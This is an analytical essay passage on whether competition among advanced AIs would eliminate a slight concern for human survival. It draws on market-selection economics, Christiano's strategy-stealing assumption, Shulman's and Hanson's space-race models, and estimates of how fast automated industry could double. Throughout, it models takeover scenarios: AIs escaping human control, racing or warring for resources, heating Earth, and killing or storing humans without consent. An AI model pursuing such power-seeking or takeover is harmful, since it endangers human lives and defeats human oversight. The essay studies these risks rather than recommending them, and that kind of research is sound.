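Economists have argued since the 1950s about whether competition removes firms that pursue anything other than profit. *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis* (Dutta and Radner, 1999) traces the idea to Armen Alchian and Milton Friedman. Alchian wrote in 1950 that the economic system selects firms that make a profit and that firms that make losses disappear. This is a fairly mild test, since a firm with a healthy profit can give some of it away and still pass. Friedman's 1953 version was stricter. He argued that a firm whose behaviour is inconsistent with maximizing its returns will usually shrink, and that it can survive only if outsiders keep putting money into it.

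Dutta and Radner modeled the argument and got the opposite answer. In their model, a firm adds its randomly varying earnings to its capital, pays some of that capital out to investors, and fails if the capital reaches zero. Returns on capital diminish as the firm grows, so a manager who maximizes the value of the payouts keeps only a limited reserve and pays out everything above it. Because the reserve never exceeds that limit, a long enough run of losses is certain to wipe it out eventually, and the profit-maximizing firm fails.

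A firm that pays out a constant amount smaller than its average earnings has a chance of surviving forever, because its capital tends to rise. Suppose a firm has 100 units of capital, its earnings average 10 a year with a standard deviation of 20, and it pays out 5 a year. By the standard formula for this kind of random process, its chance of ever failing is about 8 percent. If it paid out all 10, it would be certain to fail. Dutta and Radner add that if new firms behave in sufficiently varied ways and investors accept less than the highest possible return, some of these cautious firms will find funding. After a long time, practically all the surviving firms will be ones that did not maximize profits.

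This is good evidence that firms other than profit maximizers can survive competition, but weak evidence that a kind AI would. The profit maximizer in the model fails because it pays its investors too much. An AI that wanted only to grow would give nothing away, so it would have better odds of surviving than a firm that pays out a steady 5 a year. Humans would need a kind AI to give something away and still survive, as that firm does, but the firm doesn't outcompete one that keeps everything.

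Yan (2008), in *Natural Selection in Financial Markets*, models investors who are wrong about how fast the economy will grow. If all investors have the same preferences, the mistaken ones eventually lose out to the well-informed ones, but when Yan calibrated the model he found this process "excessively slow." If preferences differ even slightly, an investor who is persistently and badly wrong can come to dominate the market, because survival also depends on patience and attitudes to risk.

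Kogan, Ross and colleagues (2004), in *The Price Impact and Survival of Irrational Traders*, analyze a similar market, and a formula from their model makes it possible to put years on the process. In the simplest version, where both traders have the same moderate aversion to risk, the typical ratio of the mistaken trader's wealth to the other's shrinks at a yearly rate of

*e*² / 2*σ*²,

where *e* is the error in the growth rate and *σ* is how much the economy's growth varies from year to year. If *σ* is 15 percent and the trader's estimate is off by one percentage point, the rate is about 0.22 percent a year, and it takes about 310 years for the typical ratio to fall to one half. Even then luck plays a large part. The mistaken trader still has about a 28 percent chance of being the richer of the two. An error one tenth as large takes a hundred times as long to have the same effect.

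A gift lacks this last advantage, because halving a gift only halves the handicap. But the handicap from sparing Earth is much smaller. In an economy growing at 5 percent a year, giving up 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of one's resources reduces growth by about two parts in a hundred billion a year. That is a hundred-millionth of the reduction caused by the trader's one-point error.

Selection can also be fast. *Market Selection and Welfare in a Multi-asset Economy* (Fedyk, Heyerdahl-Larsen and Walden, 2013) finds that mistakes cost investors far more in markets with many assets than in the single-asset markets of earlier studies, where mistaken investors do only modestly worse. In its calibration, an investor whose expected returns are off by 20 percent loses almost 95 percent of his wealth in about 25 years, or roughly 12 percent a year. Something similar could happen to an AI that has to protect humans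 in everything it does. Limits on heat, mining, chemical waste and land use might each slow its growth by an amount that looks negligible, but together slow it significantly. This is another reason to expect the largest handicap early, when the AI's industry and the humans are in the same place.

Real markets have been slow to remove even quite large opportunities for profit. *The virtues and vices of equilibrium and the future of financial economics (2008)* follows a trading signal developed at Prediction Company, a firm where one of the paper's authors had worked. In 1975 the signal's correlation with stock price movements over the following two weeks averaged about 14 percent. By 1998 it had fallen to about 4 percent, but trading on it was still profitable. A second signal became available in 1983, after a change in reporting rules, and grew stronger for more than a decade.

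The paper also estimates how long a new opportunity should last, using the Sharpe ratio, a strategy's average excess return divided by the standard deviation of its returns. A strategy with a yearly Sharpe ratio of one, which traders consider very good, takes about four years to stand out from chance at two standard deviations. Traders then need about four more years to build a record that persuades investors to back them, so the opportunity should last at least eight years. Detection time is proportional to the inverse square of the Sharpe ratio, so a strategy with a ratio of 0.1 would take 400 years to detect.

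Anyone who allocated resources among AIs based on their results would face the same problem, because a difference of a billionth would take far too long to show. But they might be able to see the handicap directly, since a gap in an AI's solar collectors would be visible. A rival or investor who objected to the gap could refuse to deal with that AI. A tiny handicap could therefore bring a large penalty, though others would need a reason to bother punishing it.

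### Contests with thresholds

The strongest objection to this arithmetic is that the results of real contests don't vary smoothly with small differences in strength. A company goes bankrupt or it doesn't, and one bidder wins an auction while the others get nothing. If the margin is narrow, a handicap of a billionth might decide the result.

In a standard economics example, two sellers offer identical goods and buyers always choose the cheaper one. A seller whose costs are a billionth higher than its rival's can never match the rival's lowest price, so it loses every sale. If AIs bid against each other for asteroids in this way, the one that set aside a billionth for humans might lose every auction, however short the contest was.

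A tiny handicap is certain to decide a contest only if the rivals are equal in everything else and the market has no noise. When other differences exist, it changes the result only if the contest would otherwise have been almost exactly tied. Suppose two AIs are equally likely to win a contest that goes to the larger one, and their relative size at the time varies by about 10 percent for unrelated reasons. The chance that a handicap of 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ changes the winner is then about two in a billion. Over a thousand such contests, the chance that it changes even one result is about two in a million.

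Dutta and Radner's bankruptcy line works the same way. Bankruptcy is a sharp threshold, but the firm's distance from it is uncertain, so the risk of bankruptcy rises gradually with the amount the firm gives away. If the firm that pays out 5 a year also gave away 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of its average earnings, its chance of ever going bankrupt would rise by about two in ten billion.

AIs might be more evenly matched than companies, since many of them could run the same software on the same chips. But exact copies would also have the same attitude to humans, so neither would have the handicap. The case is harder if someone edits a copy to remove only its concern for humans. The original then has no other advantage to offset its handicap, and how long it lasts depends on how often the two meet in contests that a handicap of a billionth can decide.

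Random variation does little to protect an AI that spares Earth early. In the contest where relative size varies by 10 percent, an AI that is 17 percent smaller because it left Earth its sunlight wins about 3 percent of the time instead of half. If relative size varied by 50 percent, it would win only about 35 percent of the time.

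## Competing first and spending on humans later

The fifth premise of the objection from rivalry fails if AIs can delay being kind to humans until no rival could gain an advantage from it. Until then, a kind AI would behave just like one that doesn't care about humans, so competition couldn't favour one over the other. But the delayed kindness helps humans only if they survive the competition.

### Copying a rival's strategy

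Christiano named the general idea the strategy-stealing assumption in 2019. He had in mind humans with loyal AIs competing against AIs that had escaped human control. The assumption is that for any method such an AI could use to gain influence over the distant future, a group of humans of similar strength has a matching method that wins them about as much "flexible influence". Influence is flexible when its holder can decide later what to do with it, as with money, computers and territory.

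Suppose a rogue AI controls 1 percent of the world's resources and humans control the other 99. The humans could divide into 99 groups, each as strong as the AI, and each group could do whatever the AI does. The hundred competitors would then differ only in what they planned to do with the resources they won. By symmetry, each should expect to end up with a hundredth of the total, so the humans together should expect 99 percent.

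Christiano took this argument from Jessica Taylor, who had proved a version of it in *Strategies for coalitions in unit sum games*. She considers games in which players divide a fixed prize under rules that treat everyone alike. If a coalition has at least (*k* − 1)/*k* of the players and knows how the others will play, it can split into *k* − 1 groups the size of the opposition and have each group play as the opposition does. By symmetry, the coalition can then expect (*k* − 1)/*k* of the prize.

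Minorities have no such guarantee, and Taylor describes a game that shows why. Each player picks one of *k* options, and everyone who picked the majority's option splits the prize equally. If 51 percent of the players agree beforehand on a random option, each outsider has only a 1/*k* chance of matching them. With a hundred options, the other 49 percent can expect at most 1 percent of the prize between them. So a kind AI among ten equals can't count on a tenth of the future, since the other nine might unite against it. But they would need a reason to target that AI rather than another, and its kindness doesn't give them a reason if it postpones acting on it.

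Christiano listed eleven ways in which the assumption could fail. One reader thought them serious enough to make the assumption more or less false. Humans quarrel and obey laws and customs that a rogue AI would ignore. They also die from pandemics, food shortages or a loss of oxygen, none of which would hurt an AI. Most of these problems don't apply when both competitors are AIs. A kind AI doesn't eat or breathe, and it can be as single-minded as its rival, so it is better placed to copy that rival than the humans Christiano had in mind.

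The failures that come from a competitor's goals also apply to a kind AI. Another reader, who sorted most of Christiano's list into groups, pointed out that people want more than influence over the distant future. They also want to stay alive, keep in touch with the world without going insane, and have other things along the way. A kind AI wants people at least to stay alive. If it copies an indifferent rival perfectly, it may win its full share of the universe with no humans left alive.

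The same reader noted that Taylor's proof needs a fixed prize, but real contests can destroy what the players are fighting over. Someone can threaten to destroy it, which might turn humans into hostages. Small groups also have little reason to provide goods that everyone shares. Earth's air is one such good for AIs that care about humans. If ten equal AIs pollute it and one stops, that AI bears the whole burden of stopping, but pollution falls by only a tenth.

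### The cost of carrying a goal for later

In 2012 Carl Shulman, a researcher on the long-term future, estimated how small a disadvantage postponement would be in a race to settle the universe. He imagined two neighbouring civilizations that set out at around the same time. The "Eudaimonians" want to fill star systems with people living rich and happy lives, while the "Locusts" want only to expand as fast as they can. Both send out self-replicating probes, which build more probes from the material at each star and send those on.

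Shulman's Eudaimonians build nothing pleasant until they have settled the most distant galaxies within reach. Until then, their probes differ from Locust probes only in carrying extra instructions, either a description of what to do at the end or an order to obey messages sent later. A probe already needs an AI, star maps and a technical library, perhaps many exabytes (billions of gigabytes) in all, so the instructions might add a billionth to its data. Because data makes up a small part of a probe's mass, Shulman guesses that the instructions would slow the probe by about a trillionth. Over 10 billion light-years, the Eudaimonians would fall a hundredth of a light-year behind the Locusts.

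Chance would easily outweigh a gap of that size, since stars aren't evenly spaced and probes run into debris and exploding stars. Shulman admits that a trillionth would still be too much if the race went on forever, because the Locusts would eventually get ahead and enclose the Eudaimonians. But the expansion of the universe limits how far anyone can go. If the two civilizations start ten light-years apart, the Locusts would have to travel ten trillion light-years to overtake the Eudaimonians on their own side of the sky, which is about 600 times the distance to the edge of reachable space. This conclusion depends on the estimate being roughly right. If the instructions slowed the probes by a millionth, the Locusts would overtake them after only ten million light-years.

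The instructions also have to survive billions of years of copying. Living things mutate because their copying is error-prone and nothing checks most of the results against a master. A probe can carry several copies of its goals and compare them. If each copy has an independent one-in-a-million chance of getting a particular bit wrong, a majority vote among three copies gets it wrong about three times in a trillion, and among five copies about once in a hundred thousand trillion. This protects against copying errors, but not against a probe that decides to rewrite its goals or a rival that rewrites them.

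A reader of Shulman's argument objected that waiting so long takes great foresight and self-control. Shulman answered that programming self-control into a probe is easier than finding a patient human. Another reader doubted that anyone would bother to add the instructions, since a probe that only reproduces is simpler to build and the builder gains nothing personally from the distant happiness. Shulman thought builders would be more likely to add them, because launching the first probes would take an enormous mobilization and few people would support a plan to create Locusts. Both points apply to AIs. A slightly kind AI already has a motive to add the instructions, but an early AI with poor control over its successors might be unable to do so.

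### A race that burns what it captures

The economist Robin Hanson had described a less hopeful race in *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998). To explain why astronomers see no sign of alien civilizations, he asked how colonists would behave after spreading for so many generations that only the fastest remained at the front. He assumed that nobody could enforce property rights in unsettled star systems, so the first to arrive would get each one. He also assumed that the colonists' values differed or could change, that each colony made its own decisions, and that technology had stopped improving.

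The central calculation is short. If a colony has gathered resources *R* by the time it launches, each probe costs *C*, and *A* probes have to set out for one to survive the trip, then the colony's expected number of surviving offspring is

*G* = *R* / (*C* × *A*).

Suppose *G* were ten at the front of the wave. Some colony could then launch earlier, with fewer resources, or aim for stars farther away. It would have fewer surviving offspring, but they would be ahead of everyone else's, and soon its descendants would form the front. Colonies can keep making this trade until *G* falls to one. So at the front, each colony uses everything it can gather to launch probes, and on average one survives.

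Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that burns the easy fuel and leaves the slow-burning trunks mostly untouched. Colonists who fall behind abandon their systems and chase the wave rather than settle down, if they keep the values that selection favoured at the front. Hanson (2008) explains in *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, which presents a later version of the model, that good luck might restore the position of a colonist whom bad luck put behind, so families that give up too easily become rare near the front. He gives at least a 5 percent chance that the whole package of assumptions applies well to at least a twentieth of our descendants.

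The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Hanson's race eliminates colonists who stop to enjoy themselves, but Shulman's Eudaimonians don't stop until they have little chance of reaching the front again. The race wouldn't eliminate their stored instructions either. If probes hopped ten light-years at a time to the edge of the reachable universe, the journey would take about 1.65 billion generations, while the formulas for selection imply that eliminating a trait with a handicap of a trillionth would take trillions of generations.

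The race might also have far fewer generations than that. *Eternity in six hours*, a paper by Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg, describes launching probes from one solar system directly to every reachable galaxy, where each probe's offspring would spread to the surrounding stars. This is closer to two generations than to a billion. *Space races*, a follow-up, contrasts this with Hanson's short hops, which give evolution many chances to act. But the long-range settlers in *Space races* aren't trying to go as fast as possible, and the paper acknowledges that competition among them might lead to different strategies.

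Shulman and Hanson do disagree about how many resources would be left unburned. Shulman agrees that the Eudaimonians would burn resources for speed at first, since a faster start wins them more stars later. But he argues that extra speed gains them less as the reachable universe fills up, and that they have no reason to burn the last systems they settle. Hanson's colonists care about staying at the front for its own sake, so they do not slow down in this way.

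### Goals that a patient AI cannot copy

Carlsmith returned to this problem in a 2025 talk on whether good values can survive competition. He separates two kinds of trouble. In the first, everyone loses, as in an arms race that both sides would rather avoid, and an agreement could in principle prevent the waste. In the second, the strategy-stealing assumption is false because some competitors' goals give them an advantage.

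His main example is a power-maximizing AI, which wants only to grow and take resources. Such an AI might reach a galaxy and burn nearly all of it to travel 1 percent faster to the next. An AI that wants to make paperclips would hate to do this, since it needs the galaxy for paperclips, and a kind AI would hate it too, so the two could agree not to. Neither could make that agreement with the power maximizer, which likes burning galaxies. A 1 percent advantage is also far too large for chance to obscure. If the faster AI starts ten light-years behind, it catches up after only a thousand light-years, rather than Shulman's ten trillion.

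The kind AI therefore has to burn its galaxies as well, or lose them. Carlsmith, who is concerned with how much good the whole future contains, would consider this a disaster, but it matters much less to whether humans survive. Suppose the kind AI ends up with half of the roughly 2 × 10²¹ reachable stars and has burned all but a millionth of them. It still has 10¹⁵ stars, and giving humans one would take a millionth of a billionth of what remains. Power maximizers do more harm to humans by preventing the contest from ending, because an AI that postpones spending on humans until afterwards would never get to do it. Carlsmith points out that power maximizers might attack at any time and would enjoy building weapons, so a rival couldn't talk them into disarming.

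Other items on Carlsmith's list concern a kind AI more directly:

- **Moral constraints.** An AI that refuses to lie, steal or kill can't copy a rival whose best plan involves doing so.
- **Vulnerabilities that rivals don't share.** Carlsmith's example is having to protect frail biological humans.
- **Less concern about drifting values.** An AI that doesn't mind what its successors want can skip the work of checking them.
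- **Haste.** An AI that doesn't stop to ask whether its plan is a mistake can act sooner than one that does.

He concedes that the argument about power maximizers is slightly unfair, because he picks the rival whose goals beat everyone else's. An AI that wants power only for its own sake might never appear, or might stay weak. He still thinks competition pushes minds towards valuing power in itself. He also thinks the best futures would probably require limits on such AIs, though he finds the necessary degree of control frightening.

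A commenter on the talk was more optimistic. He put the chance that conflict in space is defence-dominant at around 80 percent, so he thought letting power maximizers compete freely would lose about 20 percent of the future's value on average. The 20 percent comes from counting no loss if defence dominates and a total loss if it doesn't. He argued that resources in space are far apart and hard to reach quickly, so whoever arrives first can guard them with a small part of what they yield. He acknowledged that the most efficient large structures might be easy targets because they can't dodge.

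He also set aside vacuum decay, a hypothetical event in which a patch of space collapses into a lower-energy state and the collapse spreads, destroying everything it reaches. He put the chance that some agent could cause it at about 40 percent. If it is possible, a single power with few resources could ruin everyone's share. Anyone who thinks a power maximizer would do this would find the 20 percent estimate too low, though it is hard to see what the maximizer would gain.

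Millidge makes the physical case at greater length in *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant*, but warns that he isn't a physicist. Robert Wiblin, who presents the argument in a video, concludes that mature civilizations will probably keep whichever galaxies they settle first. Lasers can strike without warning, but their aim can't change during a journey of millions of years, so they mostly threaten things that stay put. Invasion ships have to stop when they arrive, and Marginal Revolution's *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026) quotes an explanation of why stopping takes so much fuel. The invader can't expect anyone at the destination to slow it down, so it has to carry its braking fuel with it, and the launch has to accelerate that fuel too.

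By the rocket equation, a ship that travels at half the speed of light and brakes with an exhaust moving at a tenth of the speed of light, close to the best that fusion could achieve, needs to set out with 243 tonnes for every tonne that comes to rest. The first settlers need as much fuel, but they arrive at an empty galaxy, while an invader faces inhabitants who have had millions of years to arm themselves. Hanson reached a similar conclusion about single star systems in 2008. He thought even moderately developed systems could fend off invaders with few resources, though attackers might have the resources for weapons that destroy a system from far away.

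If this is right, an AI can stop competing and start spending once its territory is secure, even if power maximizers hold the territory next door. But the evidence concerns distances of light-years or more. Earth is only eight light-minutes from the Sun and just over one light-second from the Moon. The first AIs to compete will be on Earth, where a weapon can arrive within half an hour.

### What can wait

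Shulman's Eudaimonians can put off creating happy people because the raw materials will still be there in a billion years. A kind AI could also put off some of its help for the eight billion people alive now for a very long time, but they would need some of it immediately.

An AI could compete first and give humans territory later. A whole galaxy is about one part in twenty billion of what AIs can reach, and an AI could keep a promise of one as easily in ten million years as now. It could also restore a ruined Earth later, as long as somebody or something remained to restore it for. If the AI's industry boiled the oceans, the steam would have to lose about 4 × 10²⁷ joules before it all rained out again. A steam atmosphere radiates less than 300 watts per square metre, so this would take roughly 800 years with a shade blocking all the sunlight. The AI could then restock the seas from stored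 genomes, but species that nobody had recorded would be gone.

People can't wait until the contest is over for air, a bearable temperature and food. They survive for minutes without breathable air, and for hours or days in lethal heat or cold. The world's grain stores hold very roughly 800 million tonnes, which would feed everyone for four or five months if they ate nothing else. If the decisive part of the contest lasts longer than that, food production has to continue during it.

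Heat would become a problem quickly. An industry that started at humanity's present energy use and doubled it every month would use about 10¹⁶ watts after nine months. If that energy came from fusion, or from collectors in space that beamed it down, it would add about 20 watts to every square metre of Earth's surface, enough to warm the planet by about six degrees Celsius. The extra water vapour in the air would probably double the warming. To prevent this, a kind AI would have to limit its industry on Earth or move it into space earlier than its rivals did, and a rival that did neither would pull ahead.

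Hanson's work gives a reason to expect the pressure on Earth to come early. In his models, colonists who care about staying at the front don't launch probes until growth at home has begun to slow, because waiting lets them send more. He infers that such colonists would not leave our solar system in earnest until its economy had slowed. If AIs followed the same logic, they would build up the solar system as intensively as they could before racing to other stars, so the part of the contest that humans had to survive would take place near Earth.

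A kind AI in this position can postpone nearly everything it might wish to do for humans, but it has to keep them alive while its holdings grow. After perhaps fifteen or twenty doublings, a living Earth would be a small part of what it owns. That would take less than two years at one doubling a month, or fifteen to twenty years at one a year.

### Shelters and stored brains

The AI could shrink the remainder further by giving up the planet and keeping the people in sealed shelters, where lamps grow the food. If each person again gets 10 kilowatts, a hundred times the power of a human body, we can easily compare the share of its power an AI would need to spend when it has 10¹⁶ watts, the point where Earth is overheating, and when it has 10¹⁸ watts.

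| What the AI keeps during the build-out | Power it takes | Share of 10¹⁶ watts | Share of 10¹⁸ watts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth with all its sunlight | 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts | More than it has, so it has to limit industry on Earth instead | 17% |
| Eight billion people in shelters | 8 × 10¹³ watts | 0.8% | 0.008% |
| A million people in shelters | 10¹⁰ watts | 0.0001% | 0.000001% |
| Brains or brain records of everyone | Little after the initial work | Close to zero | Close to zero |

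Sheltering everyone would take four times as much power as humanity uses today, and the AI would have to build shelters for eight billion people before the planet became unlivable. An AI that had to start early would find it much easier to shelter a million. It could also stockpile food instead of growing it, since a million people eat about 250,000 tonnes of dry food a year, little more than one very large cargo ship can carry. Humanity would survive, but 99.99 percent of the people now alive would not. An AI that faintly preferred for the species to continue would be satisfied, but one that faintly preferred for people to get what they want would have failed almost completely.

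People in shelters also depend on the AI that runs them. If that AI loses a war, they probably die too, and gathering them in a few places makes it easier for another AI to threaten them.

Stored records avoid most of these difficulties. Eight billion human brains weigh about 11 million tonnes and would fit in a cube 220 metres on a side. An AI that knew how to preserve them well enough to read their structure later could store them somewhere cold. It could also scan them and keep only the data, protected against copying errors in the way Shulman describes. Either way, it could postpone nearly all its spending on humans. It could compete at full strength for a million years, then run the minds on computers or build new bodies for them. Genomes would be even easier to store, at about 1.5 gigabytes per person, but the AI could use them to recreate only the species, not the individual people.

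Whether anyone survives this depends on what counts as survival. Some philosophers think that a person continues wherever their memories and character continue, and on that view people could survive being stored as records and later revived. Others think that a person is a living human body, or that a copy is somebody new who falsely remembers being the original. On those views the AI would have killed everyone and later made replicas. Many people who have never read philosophy would say the same, particularly if the AI didn't ask them first. Humans stored as records also couldn't object to what the AI did with them. It might revive them in an altered form that suited it better, as Yudkowsky and Soares fear, or never revive them.

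An AI that believes a stored brain is a surviving person can be kind to humans while losing almost no ground to its rivals, and it might sincerely think it had spared humanity. An AI that accepts what most humans would count as their own death has to keep them breathing, which is harder to postpone and takes far more resources at the start. Competition would therefore favour kind AIs that hold the convenient view of survival over kind AIs that care whether people agree with it.

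## Races and wars in which a short delay decides the winner

An AI can postpone most of what it might do for humans, but it has to keep them alive while the contest near Earth goes on. If that makes it a few weeks slower than a rival, the delay may matter far more than the resources it leaves to humans. Premise 4 of the objection from rivalry, that the contest is long enough or sharp enough for sparing humans to decide who ends up in control, is most plausible here. Christiano's account of how humanity would probably die after an AI takeover depends on it.

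### Christiano's argument from war

In his 2023 comment under *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano listed four ways AIs might end up killing humanity, starting with war between powerful AIs. AIs at war may have to develop as fast as they can or take what they need from humans, because the loser may get nothing. If all of them waited two days, they would together lose only about one part in a trillion of the reachable universe, but "one actor going a couple of days faster" can end up with a much larger share than it otherwise would.

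He thought weak AIs might kill many people during a takeover for basically the same reason. They might carry out threats, or be unable to make sure humans were harmless without killing them. In this case the AI's opponent is humanity, which is still strong enough to be a peer. He listed AIs with unusual preferences, such as wanting to turn Earth into a giant data centre, below these two cases. He thought the least likely case was an AI that didn't care about humans and killed everyone for resources. He put the chance that a takeover would kill billions at about 50 percent.

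In a war, an AI might also want what humans already have. If an AI that runs a tenth of the world's industry captured the rest intact, it would become ten times larger. An industry that doubles every year would take about 3.3 years to grow that much. The AI would gain far less by ignoring the climate for a month. The gain from capture shrinks as the AIs build their own industry, and once they have a thousand times today's capacity, everything humans own would add only a tenth of a percent.

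### What a delay costs one competitor

Suppose two AIs are the same size and each doubles its industry in a time *D*. If one of them stops growing for a time *d* to spare humans, its size relative to its rival becomes

2^(−*d*/*D*).

A 30-day delay leaves an AI at 94 percent of its rival's size if both double in size every year, and at 50 percent if they double every month. That ratio then stays the same for as long as both grow at the same rate.

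How much a gap matters depends on the contest. Economists often describe contests with a formula for the chance that a competitor of strength *x* beats one of strength *y*:

*p* = *x*^*m* / (*x*^*m* + *y*^*m*).

The number *m* measures how decisively a lead wins. When *m* is 1, the contest is like a lottery in which each side holds tickets in proportion to its strength, and a side that is 10 percent stronger wins 52 percent of the time. When *m* is 10, the same side wins 72 percent of the time, and when *m* is 100 it practically always wins. Putting the two formulas together, the AI that waited wins with probability

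*p* = 1 / (1 + 2^(*md*/*D*)).

| Doubling time | Relative size after a 30-day delay | Chance of winning, *m* = 1 | Chance of winning, *m* = 10 | Chance after a 2-day delay, *m* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 months | 97% | 49% | 42% | 49% |
| 1 year | 94% | 49% | 36% | 49% |
| 3 months | 80% | 44% | 9% | 46% |
| 1 month | 50% | 33% | 0.1% | 39% |
| 1 week | 5% | 5% | About 1 in 8 trillion | 12% |

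Losing sunlight matters far less than delay, so if sparing humans makes a mature AI lose a contest with another, delay will be the reason. An AI that owns the Sun's output and gives up Earth's share is smaller by a fraction of 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, which lowers its chance of winning by about *m* × 10⁻¹⁰, or one in a billion if *m* is 10. For an AI that doubles every year, giving up the sunlight is equivalent to starting 20 milliseconds late. Lowering its chance of winning by one percentage point would require an *m* of about 90 million, and then a rival that was ahead by a millionth for any other reason would be almost certain to win.

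The last column of the table is closest to Christiano's example of a couple of days. A delay that short is nearly harmless if industry doubles every year, but serious if it doubles every week and leads are decisive. The table is probably too pessimistic where it combines long delays with short doubling times. An industry that can double in a week can presumably also move its dirtiest work off the planet, or build shelters, much faster than one that takes a year. The loss depends on how many doublings the AI misses, *d*/*D*, which stays about the same if the delay and the doubling time shrink together.

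### How decisive a lead would be

If two AIs are racing to claim empty territory and neither attacks the other, *m* is about 1. Each keeps claiming territory until none is left, and their final shares are proportional to their sizes.

A race for space could be more lopsided than that. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) raises the possibility that a country with 60 percent of the world's output could grab more than 90 percent of the solar system's resources, but treats this as a key uncertainty. If we read the formula as giving shares instead of chances, a 90 percent share corresponds to an *m* of about 5.4. With that value and a doubling time of a year, an AI that waited 30 days would get 42 percent of the solar system instead of half.

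A lead may be even more decisive in war. Davidson and MacAskill, in *When will AI transform the physical world?*, suggest that having twice a rival's output could mean a 30-year technological advantage, enough for military dominance. If dominance means winning 99 times out of 100, *m* is about 6.6. That estimate assumes the lead lasts long enough to produce better weapons, so it may not apply to a war that starts a week after one side slows down.

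In the simplest mathematical model of battle, which the British engineer Frederick Lanchester published in 1916, the larger of two equally capable forces always wins, so *m* is effectively infinite. But the winner loses more of its force when its lead is smaller. If one AI brings 94 percent of its rival's force, the rival wins with a third of its own force left. If the rival's lead is only 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, it wins with 0.003 percent of its force left, and any third AI could finish it off. Such an even fight is a bad way to gain resources, which is one reason rational rivals might prefer a deal.

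Fights can also favour the defender. Suppose an attacker needs three times the defender's strength to win, an old rule of thumb for land battles. An AI would then become vulnerable only after falling about 1.6 doublings behind, which would take 19 months if its rival doubled in strength every year and about seven weeks if the rival doubled every month. A delay of a few days would matter only if some other disadvantage had already brought the AI close to that threshold.

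### Why slight kindness would not pay for the delay

Whether the delay would ruin a kind AI's chances is a separate matter from whether a slightly kind AI would accept it. Suppose the winner of a contest between two equal AIs gets everything, and one of them values humans at a billionth of its resources. A short delay costs it a fraction of its expected winnings equal to about

0.35 × *m* × *d*/*D*.

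With *m* at 1 and a doubling time of a year, it would wait about a tenth of a second. An AI that valued humans at a thousandth of its resources would wait about a day. To accept a 30-day delay, it would have to value humans at nearly 3 percent of everything it could win, or about 28 percent if *m* were 10. Delay does more harm when there are more rivals. Among ten equal AIs with *m* at 10, one that waited 30 days would lose about 41 percent of its expected winnings.

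Random differences between the AIs help less here than they did with tiny handicaps. Suppose the gap between two AIs' start dates varies with a standard deviation of 90 days, and whoever starts first wins. A two-day delay would lower an AI's chance of winning by nearly one percentage point, so an AI that had already decided to spare humans would usually do as well as one that hadn't. But an AI that cared about humans only a billionth as much as about winning would refuse even that small loss, so the random differences would make it almost no more likely to spare them.

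The calculation assumes that an AI values twice the resources twice as much. An AI that would be nearly as happy with a single galaxy as with a billion would still want to win, because losing might leave it with nothing, but it might settle for a smaller territory that it could hold safely.

### How fast an automated industry could double

Recent estimates of the doubling time range from a couple of years to a few days, mostly because of different assumptions about technology. At the slow end, Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, assumes that AI can do all the work humans do but invents nothing new. An economy with robot workers can build its own workforce, so the number of human workers doesn't limit its growth. Binder uses the US government's input-output tables for 2017, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, to estimate how fast such an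 economy could copy itself if it reinvested everything.

Binder estimates that the economy would double about once a year, or in somewhat less than two years including construction time. If it reinvested half its output and gave the rest to people, it would double every 20 months. Robots and computer chips make up such a small part of the total that growth would slow only a little even if they were ten times as expensive. Binder thinks actual growth would be faster, since factories designed for robots should be more efficient and AIs would improve the technology.

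The start would be slower, because few of the necessary robots and machine tools exist. In Binder's model of the transition, electricity generation takes about four years to double and two more to double again. A 30-day delay during those first four years would leave an AI 1.4 percent smaller than its rival. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?* estimates that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, and that annual production was doubling every six months with human engineers and managers in charge. At that rate, production would reach 16 million a year in five years.

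*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates a shorter doubling time from what a robot earns. If robots' earnings were spent only on building more robots, their number might double within months, and outside investment would speed up this growth until factories couldn't keep up. The paper uses living things to show what might eventually be possible. Duckweed, a small floating plant, can double its mass in less than two days, and one species of bacterium can double in less than ten minutes. Engineers also routinely accept large short-term losses to build something that speeds up later growth, which evolution can't do.

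Davidson and MacAskill discuss the case for industry doubling every week and the limits that natural resources might impose. They expect the expansion to go through three stages, from AIs directing human workers, to robots that build more robots, to manufacturing that places individual atoms. How far a delay sets an AI back depends on how fast industry is growing at the time. If weekly doubling arrives only after most industry has moved into space, a delay on Earth will set back an AI that spares humans far less than the last row of the table suggests. Sparing humans is the greatest disadvantage if growth becomes that fast while most industry is still on Earth.

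The change from one stage to the next can also enlarge an earlier gap. If larger economies grow faster, as Forethought expects after full automation, any lead keeps widening. Suppose two AIs start at the same size with a doubling time of a year, and each one's percentage growth rate is proportional to its size. If one stops growing for 30 days, it will be 64 percent as large as the leader when the leader has grown tenfold and is doubling about every five weeks. It will be 26 percent as large when the leader has grown fiftyfold and is doubling every week. A month lost during the slow early stage can therefore hurt an AI as much as a shorter delay later.

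An AI that fell behind might close some of the gap by copying its rival. Forethought regards copying as the most convincing objection to the idea that a leading country would outgrow the rest of the world, since followers can buy, steal or reverse-engineer what the leader has invented. RAND says an early lead in AI might fade as rivals imitate the leader, or might let the leader shut them out permanently. A kind AI that fell a month behind could copy a rival's better factory design, but copying wouldn't get it the land or asteroids the rival had taken in the meantime. In a war, it might not have time to copy anything.

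### What a crash build-out does to people

Greenblatt partly accepted Tyre's objection in the 2024 discussion where Tyre raised it. He doubted that competition would remove a small concern for humans, since an AI that has one can still do whatever it takes to stay powerful. But he thought that in an all-out race with no coordination, sparing humans could take vastly more resources. Energy production might change Earth's temperature so much that keeping people alive would require enormous shelters. An AI that cared about humans only a millionth or a billionth as much as about everything else might not be able to spare the resources for this. He was fairly optimistic that AIs would learn to coordinate before they boiled the oceans.

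People would be in danger long before that. Nine doublings of today's energy use would produce 20 watts of waste heat per square metre, enough to make the planet much hotter, and two more would raise it to 80. Earth already absorbs about 240 watts of sunlight per square metre and can't radiate much more than 300 once its air is full of water vapour, so it would then keep heating up until the oceans evaporated. An industry that doubles yearly would go from 20 watts to 80 in two years, and one that doubles weekly would do so in two weeks.

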